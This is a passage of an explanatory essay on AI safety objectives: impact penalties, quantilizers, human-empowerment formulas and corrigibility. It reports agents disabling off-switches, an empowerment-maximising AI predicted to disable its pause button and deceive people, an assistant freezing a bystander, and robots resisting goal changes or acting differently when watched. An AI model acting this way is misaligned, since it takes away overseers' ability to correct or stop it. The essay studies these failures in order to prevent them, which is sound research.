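| Don't push a box into a corner | 0 | high | high | high |

Only the box test, from Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), shows the penalty preventing harm. In the other two tests, an agent with no penalty already behaves well, and a penalty with a badly chosen baseline makes it behave worse. Krakovna and colleagues also picked the weight for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true score, but a designer who could measure a real AI's true score would hardly need a penalty.

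Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. An ordinary agent with no penalty failed three by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off-switch. Relative reachability with the "never acted" baseline failed two, and the full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five. That version had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch.

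Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. It is based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells live or die, and small disturbances can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It loses nothing for disturbing fragile green ones, but the researchers record the damage. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, compared an agent using attainable utility preservation with one that had no penalty:

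| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |

The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration of the game, so nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered. Turner and colleagues were surprised that one goal worked so well, and that using four or eight didn't improve the results as it had in the gridworlds. Their explanation, that damage tends to affect most goals at once, is plausible but doesn't account for why adding goals helped in the gridworlds and not here.

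A crude penalty for every changed cell led to less damage than attainable utility preservation on two of the four tasks. Only the agent changed anything in those two tasks, so the number of changes roughly matched the amount of damage. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

The penalty's weight limits how useful any of these agents can be. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving entirely when the weight was too high. In the 2019 gridworlds, finishing the task also ended the agent's run, which left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues had scaled the penalty so that the penalty for this total loss equalled the weight. With a reward of 1, finishing therefore scored 0.33 at a weight of 0.67, but any weight above 1 made the score negative, so the agent never finished. They suggested starting with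 a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. If every successful plan earns the same reward, the first plan to become worthwhile is the one with the least impact, as the penalty measures it.

### Language-model agents

The agents in those experiments learned one small world from scratch. Recent agents are language models that use software tools. Most research on their side effects has tested finished agents rather than trained them to avoid harm, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

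*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of the errors a favour had caused seemed to work differently, since they could help agents keep granting favours but carry them out more safely. The penalty applied to a harm specified in advance, so the result doesn't show that a general penalty on change would work.

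Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of attainable utility preservation but replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for the action and their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The weight adjusts during use:

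new weight = old weight + *η* × (loss − *α*),

where the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, *α* is the rate of violations that the user will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* = 0.05, each violation raises the weight by 0.95*η* and each acceptable action lowers it by 0.05*η*. Nineteen acceptable actions cancel one violation, so the weight holds steady when one action in 20 is a violation. If there are more, it rises until the agent falls back on the default.

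In tests on programming tasks and text-based adventure games, the violation rates closely matched the chosen targets, even when the programming agent was stronger than its overseers and had harmful aims. The method solves the problem of how to choose the weight for an agent that makes many small decisions. However, it requires a harmless default and someone who notices each violation. It also controls only the long-run rate, so it cannot rule out a first violation that nobody can repair.

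### Quantilizers

An agent with an impact penalty still searches for the highest score, so it will tend to find harmful changes that the penalty misses. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the search itself. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she presented in 2016.

A quantilizer needs a trusted source of actions, such as a person whose likely choices it can predict. It ranks the source's possible actions by how well they serve the stated goal. It then picks at random from the best fraction *q*, weighting each action by how likely the source was to take it.

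MIRI's example of a badly specified goal is making money on the stock market with no regard for whether the market crashes. Suppose a careful trader is equally likely to make any of a million trades, one of which would crash the market and earn more than any other. An AI that maximises profit makes that trade every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable trades, so it has one chance in 10,000 of causing the crash.

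The general bound takes two steps. The top group has a total probability of *q* under the source. Picking only from that group multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/*q* and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. So for every action *a*,

*P*<sub>quantilizer</sub>(*a*) ≤ *P*<sub>source</sub>(*a*) / *q*.

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does, and adding up over all the actions, gives

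expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the source.

If a crash counts as a harm of 1, the trader's expected harm is 0.000001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001. It reaches this limit only if every harmful action is in the top group.

This result holds for any harm that the source rarely does, so nobody has to define harm to get it. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, stresses another of Taylor's theorems, that no other method can do better if all anyone knows is a limit on the source's expected harm. The post also mentions a simpler approximation, which is to draw *N* actions from the source and take the best one. A similar bound applies. Each action has only *N* chances to come up, so expected harm is at most *N* times the source's.

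### Where the bound gives out

The bound covers one decision. If the quantilizer makes 10,000 separate trades, each with a 0.0001 chance of a crash, it has about a 63% chance of causing at least one crash. The trader would have about a 1% chance over the same number of trades. The problem is worse when a disaster requires several steps. Suppose it requires three, and the trader takes each one only one time in 100, so he completes all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with *q* = 0.01 could take all three every time. Choosing the whole sequence at once restores the bound, but the AI can then be selective only once.

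The proof also requires that harm is never negative. A trader's unscored effects might average out to zero because half of his trades greatly help strangers and the other half greatly harm them, but the most profitable trades might all come from the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* gives an intuition for why the approach can still work: people may forget to mention some failures when they write down a goal, but they shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

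The strawberry task shows a deeper limit of the guarantee, which is useful only when the trusted source is much more likely to succeed than to cause a disaster. To be confident of success, the AI has to pick from a group made up mostly of working plans, so *q* can't be much larger than the source's own chance of success. Suppose a biologist acting at random from her usual repertoire would hit on a working plan one time in a trillion and do something catastrophic one time in a million. With *q* at one in a trillion, the bound on expected harm is a million catastrophes, which rules nothing out. The condition may hold for writing a letter or placing an ordinary trade.

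*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the related problem of where a trusted source comes from. It also warns that lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly, and argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers. MIRI's answer to a similar worry is that it would be bizarre for the source to hand the task to a maximiser, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it. That answer is weaker if the source is a programmer, because programmers routinely write programs that maximise something.

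Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that conservative optimisation will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It describes an alternative in which training ignores consequences beyond a short horizon and a trusted overseer rewards steps that look like good planning. In experiments with language-model agents, this prevented cheating that takes several steps, although a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval. The method therefore relies on the overseer's judgement for much of the safety that the limit on optimisation was meant to provide.

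### Which changes matter

The best case for a limit that doesn't mention human values comes from random auxiliary goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, explain why they might work. They imagine an agent that will learn its real goal only later. An Uber driver without a passenger is in this position, and she does well to wait where she can quickly reach many likely customers. If the agent has a chance *p* of learning its real goal at each step, its best policy is to maximise

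(1 − *p*) × the average reward now + *p* × the average of the best it could achieve later,

where both averages are over all the goals it might turn out to have. Protecting many possible goals therefore follows from not knowing the right one. They add a caution, which is that an agent sharing the world with people might preserve its own options by preventing them from correcting it.

Lindner and colleagues argue that a measure of impact still needs some notion of value. Many real environments are chaotic, so a small action can eventually change the weather. An agent that could predict this would find that almost everything it did left the world very different from the baseline. It would do nothing if the impact penalty had a high weight. A low weight would leave it free to act, but the penalty might not distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. The hurricane is worse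 because of what it does to people, which the size of the physical change doesn't capture.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world with a large number of well-chosen variables that are too coarse to pick up trivial changes. Lindner and colleagues reply that coarse variables still pick up changes in the weather, and that an advanced AI may replace its designers' description with a more detailed one. Choosing the variables also means deciding which changes matter, which weakens the evidence from gridworlds. Programmers who build a board with a crate, a person and an off-switch leave out almost everything unimportant, so a random goal on that board is quite likely to involve something people care about. In a world described atom by atom, nearly all random goals would concern trivial details such as the arrangement of dust.

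The agent's own abilities can also be a poor guide to harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals that aren't mentioned in their task. A farm machine that runs over a hare loses almost none of its ability to plough, sow or reap, so a penalty based on farming goals would barely change when the hare died. A penalty based on what people can do, rather than what the agent can do, would catch some harms that leave the agent's abilities intact, but not the hare's death.

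A quantilizer can do without a description of harm only because its trusted source seldom does harm, which supplies the same information. So it seems that someone or something has to indicate which changes matter to an AI that acts in the real world. As with the rescue from the burning building, this doesn't require a complete morality. It could be a rough list of things to leave alone, and if the list is too long, the main drawback is that the AI is less useful.

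*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, still found unsolved problems in defining low impact, let alone in building an AI that has it. Heat and stray air in the stadium are probably acceptable side effects. But if the AI succeeds, people will know that living tissue can be copied cell by cell, and that knowledge could change medicine, farming and warfare. Whether "nothing else" forbids such a change depends on what the person who asked for the strawberries wanted.

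## "Keep people able to pursue their goals": human empowerment as the objective

Most side-effect penalties protect the agent's own options, so a farm machine incurs almost no penalty for killing a hare. The wish could instead be to keep people able to pursue their goals, whatever those are, and to widen their choices where possible. This is attractive because the AI doesn't need to find out what anyone wants. If it clears three exits from a burning building, the people inside can decide whether to go back for a pet and which exit to use.

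This wish avoids some of the disasters that a wish for happiness could cause. Someone kept in permanent bliss can't do much, so the AI lowers its score by putting her there. It also gains nothing by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground, because its score depends on what they could achieve if they tried, regardless of what they want.

Some evidence suggests that pleasing people is a poor substitute for empowering them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, found that severe disempowerment was rare, but that so many people use assistants that thousands of potentially disempowering conversations take place every day. It warns that training assistants for short-term user satisfaction may disempower people in the long run.

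### Measuring what a person can bring about

Empowerment is the greatest mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*).

Here *A* is the action, *S′* is the later state, and *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before seeing what the person does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The difference measures how much the person's choice determines the later state.

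Suppose a woman in a hallway can walk into any of four rooms. An observer who doesn't know her choice faces four equally likely outcomes, or log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If an AI unlocks a door that leads to four more rooms, her empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. Each extra bit requires doubling the number of outcomes she can choose between.

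The outcomes have to depend on her choices. If every button in a four-button lift takes her to a random floor, she may end up on any of four floors but has 0 bits of empowerment. A two-button lift that goes to the wrong floor one time in ten gives her about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if it always worked.

### From animals to coding assistants

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure as something an agent could maximise for itself. They wanted to avoid designing and adjusting a new utility function for every task, and drew on examples from the animal kingdom, social science and games.

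Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied empowerment to the person a robot works with. Their robot has aims similar to those of Asimov's laws: it tries to preserve itself, protect its human partner and respond to what the partner does. An injured person can do less, so the robot has a reason to keep her safe without needing a definition of harm. Salge and Polani stress that the robot doesn't have to understand human language or conventions.

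Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in a large world, so Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) built assistants that used a substitute. As Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a simulated person acts at random, and the assistant tries to make the final states vary more widely.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to language models that help programmers. The assistant learns to write only the text the programmer would almost certainly have written anyway, and leaves the real decisions to her. Its training examples use the longest continuation whose combined probability, estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85% and 60%. The combined probability is 95% after the first word, then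 86%, 73% and 44%, so the example stops after three words. This help is modest, but the assistant can provide it without guessing what the program is for.

### Helping one person at another's expense

These methods serve one person, but other people may share the same environment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on a bystander by placing a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five boards with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal square and got a new goal after reaching it. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach her actual goal. Neither received a reward for the bystander's empowerment.

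Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 100 boards for each level of ability. The table gives the share of boards on which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
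| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be chance in the top two rows, but it is much too large for that in the other two. An assistant pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for his movements and had less reason to stop him.

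The assistants also caused harm in less obvious ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would still score about 50%. The program that generates the boards also starts the user where boxes can hem her in, and puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path. The rates therefore describe boards on which the user needs help and the bystander has freedom to lose. Even so, the 96% figure is striking, as is the contrast with 27% on the same boards. A wish to empower one person can be much safer for others than a wish to give her what she wants, although it doesn't protect them reliably.

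In another test, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, giving the two people equal weight. On 106 boards where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased his empowerment on 52% of them and made no significant difference on the rest. But the user reached her goals less often. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't determine the right weights.

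### One formula for everybody's power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to settle such questions with a formula for a whole population. They object that Klyubin's measure counts the states a person can produce but doesn't account for whether she could reach a goal or for the mistakes she makes. Their formula starts with goals, each a set of states that someone might want the world to be in. The AI uses a model of how a person would behave if she had each goal, and never forms a belief about which goals she actually has.

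For each goal *g*, the AI calculates a capability *C<sub>g</sub>* between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the chance that she will reach the goal, reduced by a factor *γ<sub>h</sub>* for each step it takes. With *γ<sub>h</sub>* = 0.99, a goal that she is sure to reach in ten steps counts as about 0.90. Her individual power is

*I* = log<sub>2</sub> (the sum of *C<sub>g</sub>*<sup>*ζ*</sup> over all possible goals).

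If she can reach any one of four goals immediately and with certainty, her power is 2 bits, as before. A higher exponent *ζ* gives more weight to reliability. Suppose she can choose between two certain prizes, or between two coin tosses with two different prizes each. With *ζ* = 1, either choice gives her 1 bit of power. With *ζ* = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, the certain prizes still give her 1 bit but the coin tosses give her 0, because each of the four prizes has probability ½, and 4 × (½)² = 1, which has a base-2 logarithm of 0.

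The next step combines everyone's power into one number:

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> (the sum of 2<sup>−*ξI*</sup> over all people).

The more power someone has, the smaller her term in the sum, so further gains for powerful people hardly matter. Here are some results for two people with *ξ* = 1:

| Their power in bits | Total bits | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
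| 4 and 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | just below 0 |

If both people start with 1 bit, no gain to one can justify taking away the other's last choice between two options. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose *ξ* = 1 for this reason and compared it to minimal individual rights.

The protection is weak in a larger group. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, which gives *P* = −0.58. If the AI takes one person's last choice and gives each of the others eight options, *P* rises to −0.32, so the AI would make that trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that the AI won't take a person's last bit to benefit *k* other people, who also start with 1 bit, when *k* is at most 2<sup>*ξ*</sup> − 1. Protecting that bit from gains to eight billion people would take a *ξ* of about 33. But then someone with one more bit than the least powerful person would count about eight billion times less, so the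 AI would ignore almost everyone except the least powerful.

Adding a person to the sum always lowers *P*. For example, *P* is 1.00 for two people with 2 bits each and 0.42 for three. An AI that counted newborn children would therefore have a reason to discourage births, and one that dropped the dead from the sum would have a reason to let people die. Counting only the people alive now, and continuing to count them as powerless after they die, avoids both problems, much as it did in Hibbard's average of ratings. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and about who counts as human to arise in large settings.

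### Time, risk and soft maximisation

The AI also has to compare present power with future power, and certain gains with risky ones. Its long-term score is

*L* = −log<sub>2</sub> of the expected value of (the sum of *γ<sub>r</sub>*<sup>*n*</sup> × 2<sup>−*ηP*</sup> over all future steps)<sup>*ρ*</sup>,

where *n* is the number of steps into the future. A smaller *γ<sub>r</sub>* makes later power count for less. Raising *η* makes the AI try harder to avoid periods when people have little power, and raising *ρ* makes it more averse to risk. For example, with a single step and both set to 1, a future in which *P* is certainly 2 scores 2. An even chance of 4 or 0 has the same average, but scores only 0.91.

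The AI then chooses among actions at random, favouring those with higher scores. Each action's probability is proportional to 2<sup>*β<sub>r</sub>Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the score the AI expects after taking it. If *β<sub>r</sub>* = 5, an action scoring 1 bit higher is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to always taking the highest-scoring action because they think their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, which full maximisation might destroy.

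Soft maximisation gives much less protection than a quantilizer, because no trusted source limits how likely a bad plan can become. If an error in the measure adds 5 bits to a bad plan's score, that plan becomes 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33 million, times as likely as an equally good plan without the error. Soft maximisation therefore helps most when the errors are small. Lowering *β<sub>r</sub>* reduces the effect of large errors but also makes the AI's choices more random.

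### What Heitzig and Potham prove and predict

Much of the 2026 paper shows that the formula must have this form if a measure of power is to meet certain conditions. For instance, if a person's power must add up across unrelated parts of her life, the formula for individual power needs a logarithm. Other results describe what an AI using the formula would do in small, idealised situations.

An AI that maximised Klyubin's measure would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's AI stops when people would make too many mistakes. If *β<sub>h</sub>* measures how reliably someone picks what she wants, the best number of options is about

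(*e*<sup>*β<sub>h</sub>*</sup> − 1) / (*ζ* − 1).

With *β<sub>h</sub>* = 2 and *ζ* = 2, this gives about six options. A person this unreliable picks the right one of six only 60% of the time, compared with 79% if there were three. A larger *ζ* would shorten the list, so the choice of *ζ* affects whether the AI is helpful or exasperating.

The AI also checks before acting on a command. Suppose a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%, and the AI's objective counts only her present power. Her chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once for confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham didn't count the delay from the first round, and the same person had to confirm twice.

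Promises are useful too. If the AI can bind itself, committing to its best plan in advance lets it do at least as well as it would without committing, because the person can then plan around that commitment. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person. In practice, an AI could hardly explain every detail of a complicated plan, so it would have to decide which parts to communicate.

The result about off-switches is more worrying. Suppose the AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each button gives the person an extra choice, worth 1 bit of power. In most cases the AI disables the destroy button, because using it would permanently remove the AI's help, but it usually leaves the pause button working. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If the AI expects her to use the pause button on more than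 about one step in 11, it disables that button too.

This follows from comparing the 1 bit the button adds with the 10 bits each pause removes. The more help an AI believes it provides, the less pausing it will allow. Heitzig and Potham reply that it isn't clear whether refusing to be paused is undesirable, because the AI refuses only when refusing increases human power as the formula measures it. But people want an off-switch mainly for when the AI has measured something wrongly, and an AI that wrongly believes it is indispensable would be the most likely to disable the switch.

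Heitzig and Potham also predict several behaviours without formal proof. The AI would generally follow social norms, divide resources equally, and be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves or others. It might accidentally gain power for itself, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might also deceive people about each other. If fishermen overfish because each expects the others to, the AI could tell each one that the others are holding back. They suggest patching the objective with a penalty for such false beliefs.

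In the only experiment, from their 2025 paper, a robot and a person shared a small board on which a locked door separated the person from most of the squares. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without ever finding out which square the person wanted. This shows that the basic idea can work, but it provides little evidence about how a powerful AI would behave among many people.

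### Promises and dangerous goals

People often want to give up options. They marry, sign contracts and throw away their cigarettes. Klyubin's measure treats all of these as losses. Heitzig and Potham's formula can do better, because keeping a promise can itself be a goal. Suppose a smoker can have a cigarette tonight whenever she likes, but has only a 10% chance of going a year without one. If the AI locked her cigarettes away, that chance would rise to 90%. With these two goals and *ζ* = 2:

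| Situation | Smoke tonight | A year without smoking | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 1 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| The AI will lock them away if she asks | 1 | 0.9 | 1.81 |
| The AI has locked them away | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The AI has a good reason to offer the lock but, once she asks for it, a good reason not to close it. Heitzig and Potham's result on commitments suggests that the AI can solve this problem by binding itself in advance. This works only if the AI has a way to bind itself that it can't later undo. The outcome also depends on how the goals are counted. If the list treats smoking each of ten brands as a separate goal, the sum is 10.81 before she asks for the lock and 0.81 after the AI closes it, so closing it looks disastrous by this measure.

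Power over other people is harder to deal with. The formula counts the ability to imprison all of one's neighbours as much as the ability to plant a garden. The main safeguard is that the neighbours would lose power, and the formula protects people who have little. To calculate that loss, the AI has to predict how often someone would use a dangerous ability, and the formula assumes that other people's goals are spread evenly over the list of possible goals. If a tenth of the listed goals involve hurting someone, the AI will treat the population as extremely violent, but if none do, it may see no danger in handing out weapons. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they didn't investigate people's ability to affect each other's power.

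### A wall of lamps

A strong optimiser could exploit the measure more directly by installing a panel of 100 lamps in someone's room, each with its own switch. The occupant could then produce 2<sup>100</sup> patterns, so the panel would add 100 bits of empowerment. Unlocking a door that doubles the number of places they can go would add only 1 bit. By this measure, a prisoner with a panel would therefore have more empowerment than most free people without one.

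Allowing for human error barely changes this. If she gets each switch wrong 1% of the time, and every pattern counts as a possible goal, Heitzig and Potham's formula with *ζ* = 2 still gives the panel a value of about 97 bits. They require power to add up across unrelated activities, so the lamps count in full even if they have little to do with the rest of her life. Aversion to inequality doesn't help either, since the AI can give everyone a panel.

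The obvious reply is that hardly anyone cares which of 2<sup>100</sup> patterns the lamps show, so the patterns don't belong on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would probably leave out most of the patterns. They also warn that a list can distort the measure when some goals come in many more variations than others. In an appendix they suggest avoiding the list by treating every possible state as a goal, but then every lamp pattern would count as a goal.

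Another remedy is to weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a middle course between their approach and an assistant that learns what its user wants. This would make the lamps almost worthless, but it would also give up the wish's original attraction, which was that the AI didn't have to form beliefs about what people want.

Models of people create another loophole. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could let *β<sub>h</sub>*, the measure of how reliably someone picks what she wants, vary with her situation. The AI would then have a reason to put people in situations where they think clearly. A good night's sleep would raise *β<sub>h</sub>*, but so might a brain implant that made everyone single-minded, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them unless the implant reduces what people can achieve.

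*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that an AI using such methods can't calculate anyone's power unless its model of the world already includes the right people, their options and the consequences. A mistake in that model is therefore a safety problem. If the model leaves someone out, her power isn't counted in the sum, so the AI can take away everything she has without lowering its score.

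### Counting what someone has to choose

The formula takes five lines to write, but it contains seven numbers that somebody has to set:

| Number | What it decides |
|---|---|
| *γ<sub>h</sub>* | How much a delay in reaching a goal matters |
| *ζ* | How much reliable options count compared with unreliable ones |
| *ξ* | How far the least powerful people come first |
| *η* | How far the AI avoids periods of low power |
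| *γ<sub>r</sub>* | How much future power counts compared with present power |
| *ρ* | How strongly the AI avoids risk |
| *β<sub>r</sub>* | How strongly the AI favours the highest-scoring action |

The last number reflects how far the designers trust the formula. The other six are value judgements, and people have long argued about several, including how much to care about future generations and how much inequality to accept. Heitzig and Potham state about three dozen conditions to justify the formula's shape. Some are technical, while others are moral principles, such as the rule that everyone's power counts equally.

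Further choices remain after that. Heitzig and Potham combine power across people before combining it over time, an order they say they chose mostly for pragmatic reasons. In two places their conditions allow three different formulas, and they pick the one that avoids inequality over time or reduces uncertainty. Someone also has to supply the list of people, the possible goals, and models of human behaviour and of the world.

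Even so, this is shorter than a full description of human values. Nobody has to say how much a chimpanzee is worth or whether a frozen head is a person, except when deciding who goes on the list of people. Much of what is missing is facts about how the world works and how people behave, which an AI could learn. For a system that already has a good model of both, the formula may be fairly simple. The main exception is the list of goals, because facts alone don't determine which differences between states are worth counting, and much depends on that choice, as in the example of the lamps.

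A less ambitious use of the measure might need less precision. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could follow someone's instructions but rule out any action that would lower people's long-term power below its present level. The measure would then only have to detect large losses, and a rough list of goals might be enough for that. But the limit applies to total power, so an AI could still take away an important freedom if it offset the loss with trivial gains, such as more lamps.

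## "Let people correct you": corrigibility as the only goal

An AI that maximised human empowerment might disable its own pause button because it overestimated how much it was helping. Corrigibility would prevent this. A corrigible AI lets its principals (the designated people or bodies whose instructions it accepts) correct it, change it or shut it down, whatever it believes about its own usefulness. People who gave such an AI a bad goal could notice their mistake and fix it.

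### Why most goals resist correction

Suppose a robot's goal is to pick as much fruit as possible, ripe or not, and its owner later decides she wants only ripe fruit. The robot expects to pick 100 pieces this week under its present goal, but only 60 if she changes it. It judges both outcomes by its present goal, so it counts the change as a loss of 40 pieces and has a reason to prevent it if doing so loses fewer than 40. It could jam the owner's signal, or leave unripe fruit alone whenever she is watching. The familiar worry about off-switches is the extreme case, since a robot that is switched off picks nothing.

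Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons why people need to be able to change an AI's goal. They may have specified the wrong goal, training may have failed to instil the right one, or they may change their minds.

Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 what a corrigible AI would have to do. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their requirements roughly as follows:

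1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any AI that it builds also obeys shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has pointed to a requirement in the 2015 paper that this list leaves out: the AI must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.

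Meeting all of these at once is hard. If designers penalise refusing to shut down, the AI has a reason to stop people from asking. If they reward shutting down, it has a reason to provoke the request, as a shutdown-seeking AI does. One early approach, utility indifference, adjusts the rewards so that the AI does equally well whether or not people ask it to shut down. According to Nayebi, such methods remove some of the bad incentives but don't make the AI honest or ensure that its successors are corrigible.

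### One idea behind many rules

In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) argues that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all follow from one fairly simple idea, corrigibility, and that developers should make it an AI's only goal.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe a corrigible AI as one that regards itself as a flawed tool and works to keep its principal able to fix its flaws. They illustrate this with short cases:

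- The AI finds the refrigerator door open. If it leaves the door open by mistake, the food will spoil and nobody can undo that. If it closes the door by mistake, the principal can warm the food later. It closes the door and tells her.
- The principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry. An AI that gives the unexpired cans to a food bank is not corrigible, because it has put another aim ahead of her instruction.
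- The principal asks for pictures of cats. Having the pictures doesn't make her any more able to correct the AI, but giving orders is one of the ways she corrects it, so ignoring an order would take away some of that ability.

Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal because almost any other goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. Suppose an AI gets 100 points for accepting a correction and one point for each paperclip it makes. It will refuse any correction that would reduce its output by more than 100 paperclips. An AI whose only goal is corrigibility can still make paperclips, but only because its principal asked for them, so it has no reason to continue when she withdraws the request.

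This is a much shorter wish than a full description of human values, but nobody has measured how short it is. Harms has suggested asking people separately what a corrigible AI would do in awkward situations. Agreement would be evidence that corrigibility is a single natural concept. Some cases seem to need judgement, though. Harms thinks a corrigible AI would pull its principal out of the path of a car, since she can't correct it if she is dead, but wouldn't lock her in a tower for her own safety. To tell these cases apart, the AI has to know which kinds of help she would welcome.

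The idea may also be less simple for language models than for people. Potham and Harms found that models associate the word "corrigibility" with distracting ideas such as ethical reasoning and balancing different people's interests. They therefore use an invented word, "anapartistic", which they explain with a definition and a series of examples. "Let people correct you" is apparently not a full statement of the wish, even for a system that has learned human concepts from text.

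### A formula for the principal's power

Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, by having the AI maximise its principal's power. Like the empowerment formula, his measure considers many goals that she might have, without asking which ones she actually has. It works in four steps:

1. Draw two sets of values, *v* and *v′*, independently from a fixed distribution *Q*. The AI will use *v* to score outcomes, while *v′* are the principal's real values in this imagined case.
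2. Suppose that she acts as someone with the values *v* would act. Work out what happens, and score the outcome by *v*. The average over all draws is the matching score.
3. Suppose instead that she acts on her real values, *v′*. Work out what happens, and again score the outcome by *v*. The average over all draws is the baseline.
4. Subtract the baseline from the matching score.

In symbols,

power = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d′*)],

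where E means the average over all draws, *d* is the outcome when she acts on *v*, and *d′* is the outcome when she acts on *v′*. Both outcomes can also depend on *v′* directly, because the AI may know what she really wants from something other than her actions.

Suppose the principal is ordering dinner and is equally likely to prefer pizza or salad. Her favourite is worth 1 and the other dish is worth 0. An AI that serves pizza whatever she orders gives her no power, because the matching score and the baseline are both 0.5. If the AI serves what she orders, the matching score rises to 1 but the baseline stays at 0.5, since a dish chosen to suit one set of values will suit an independently drawn set half the time. Her power is then 0.5, so the formula correctly scores the obedient AI higher.

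### How the formula rewards ruin

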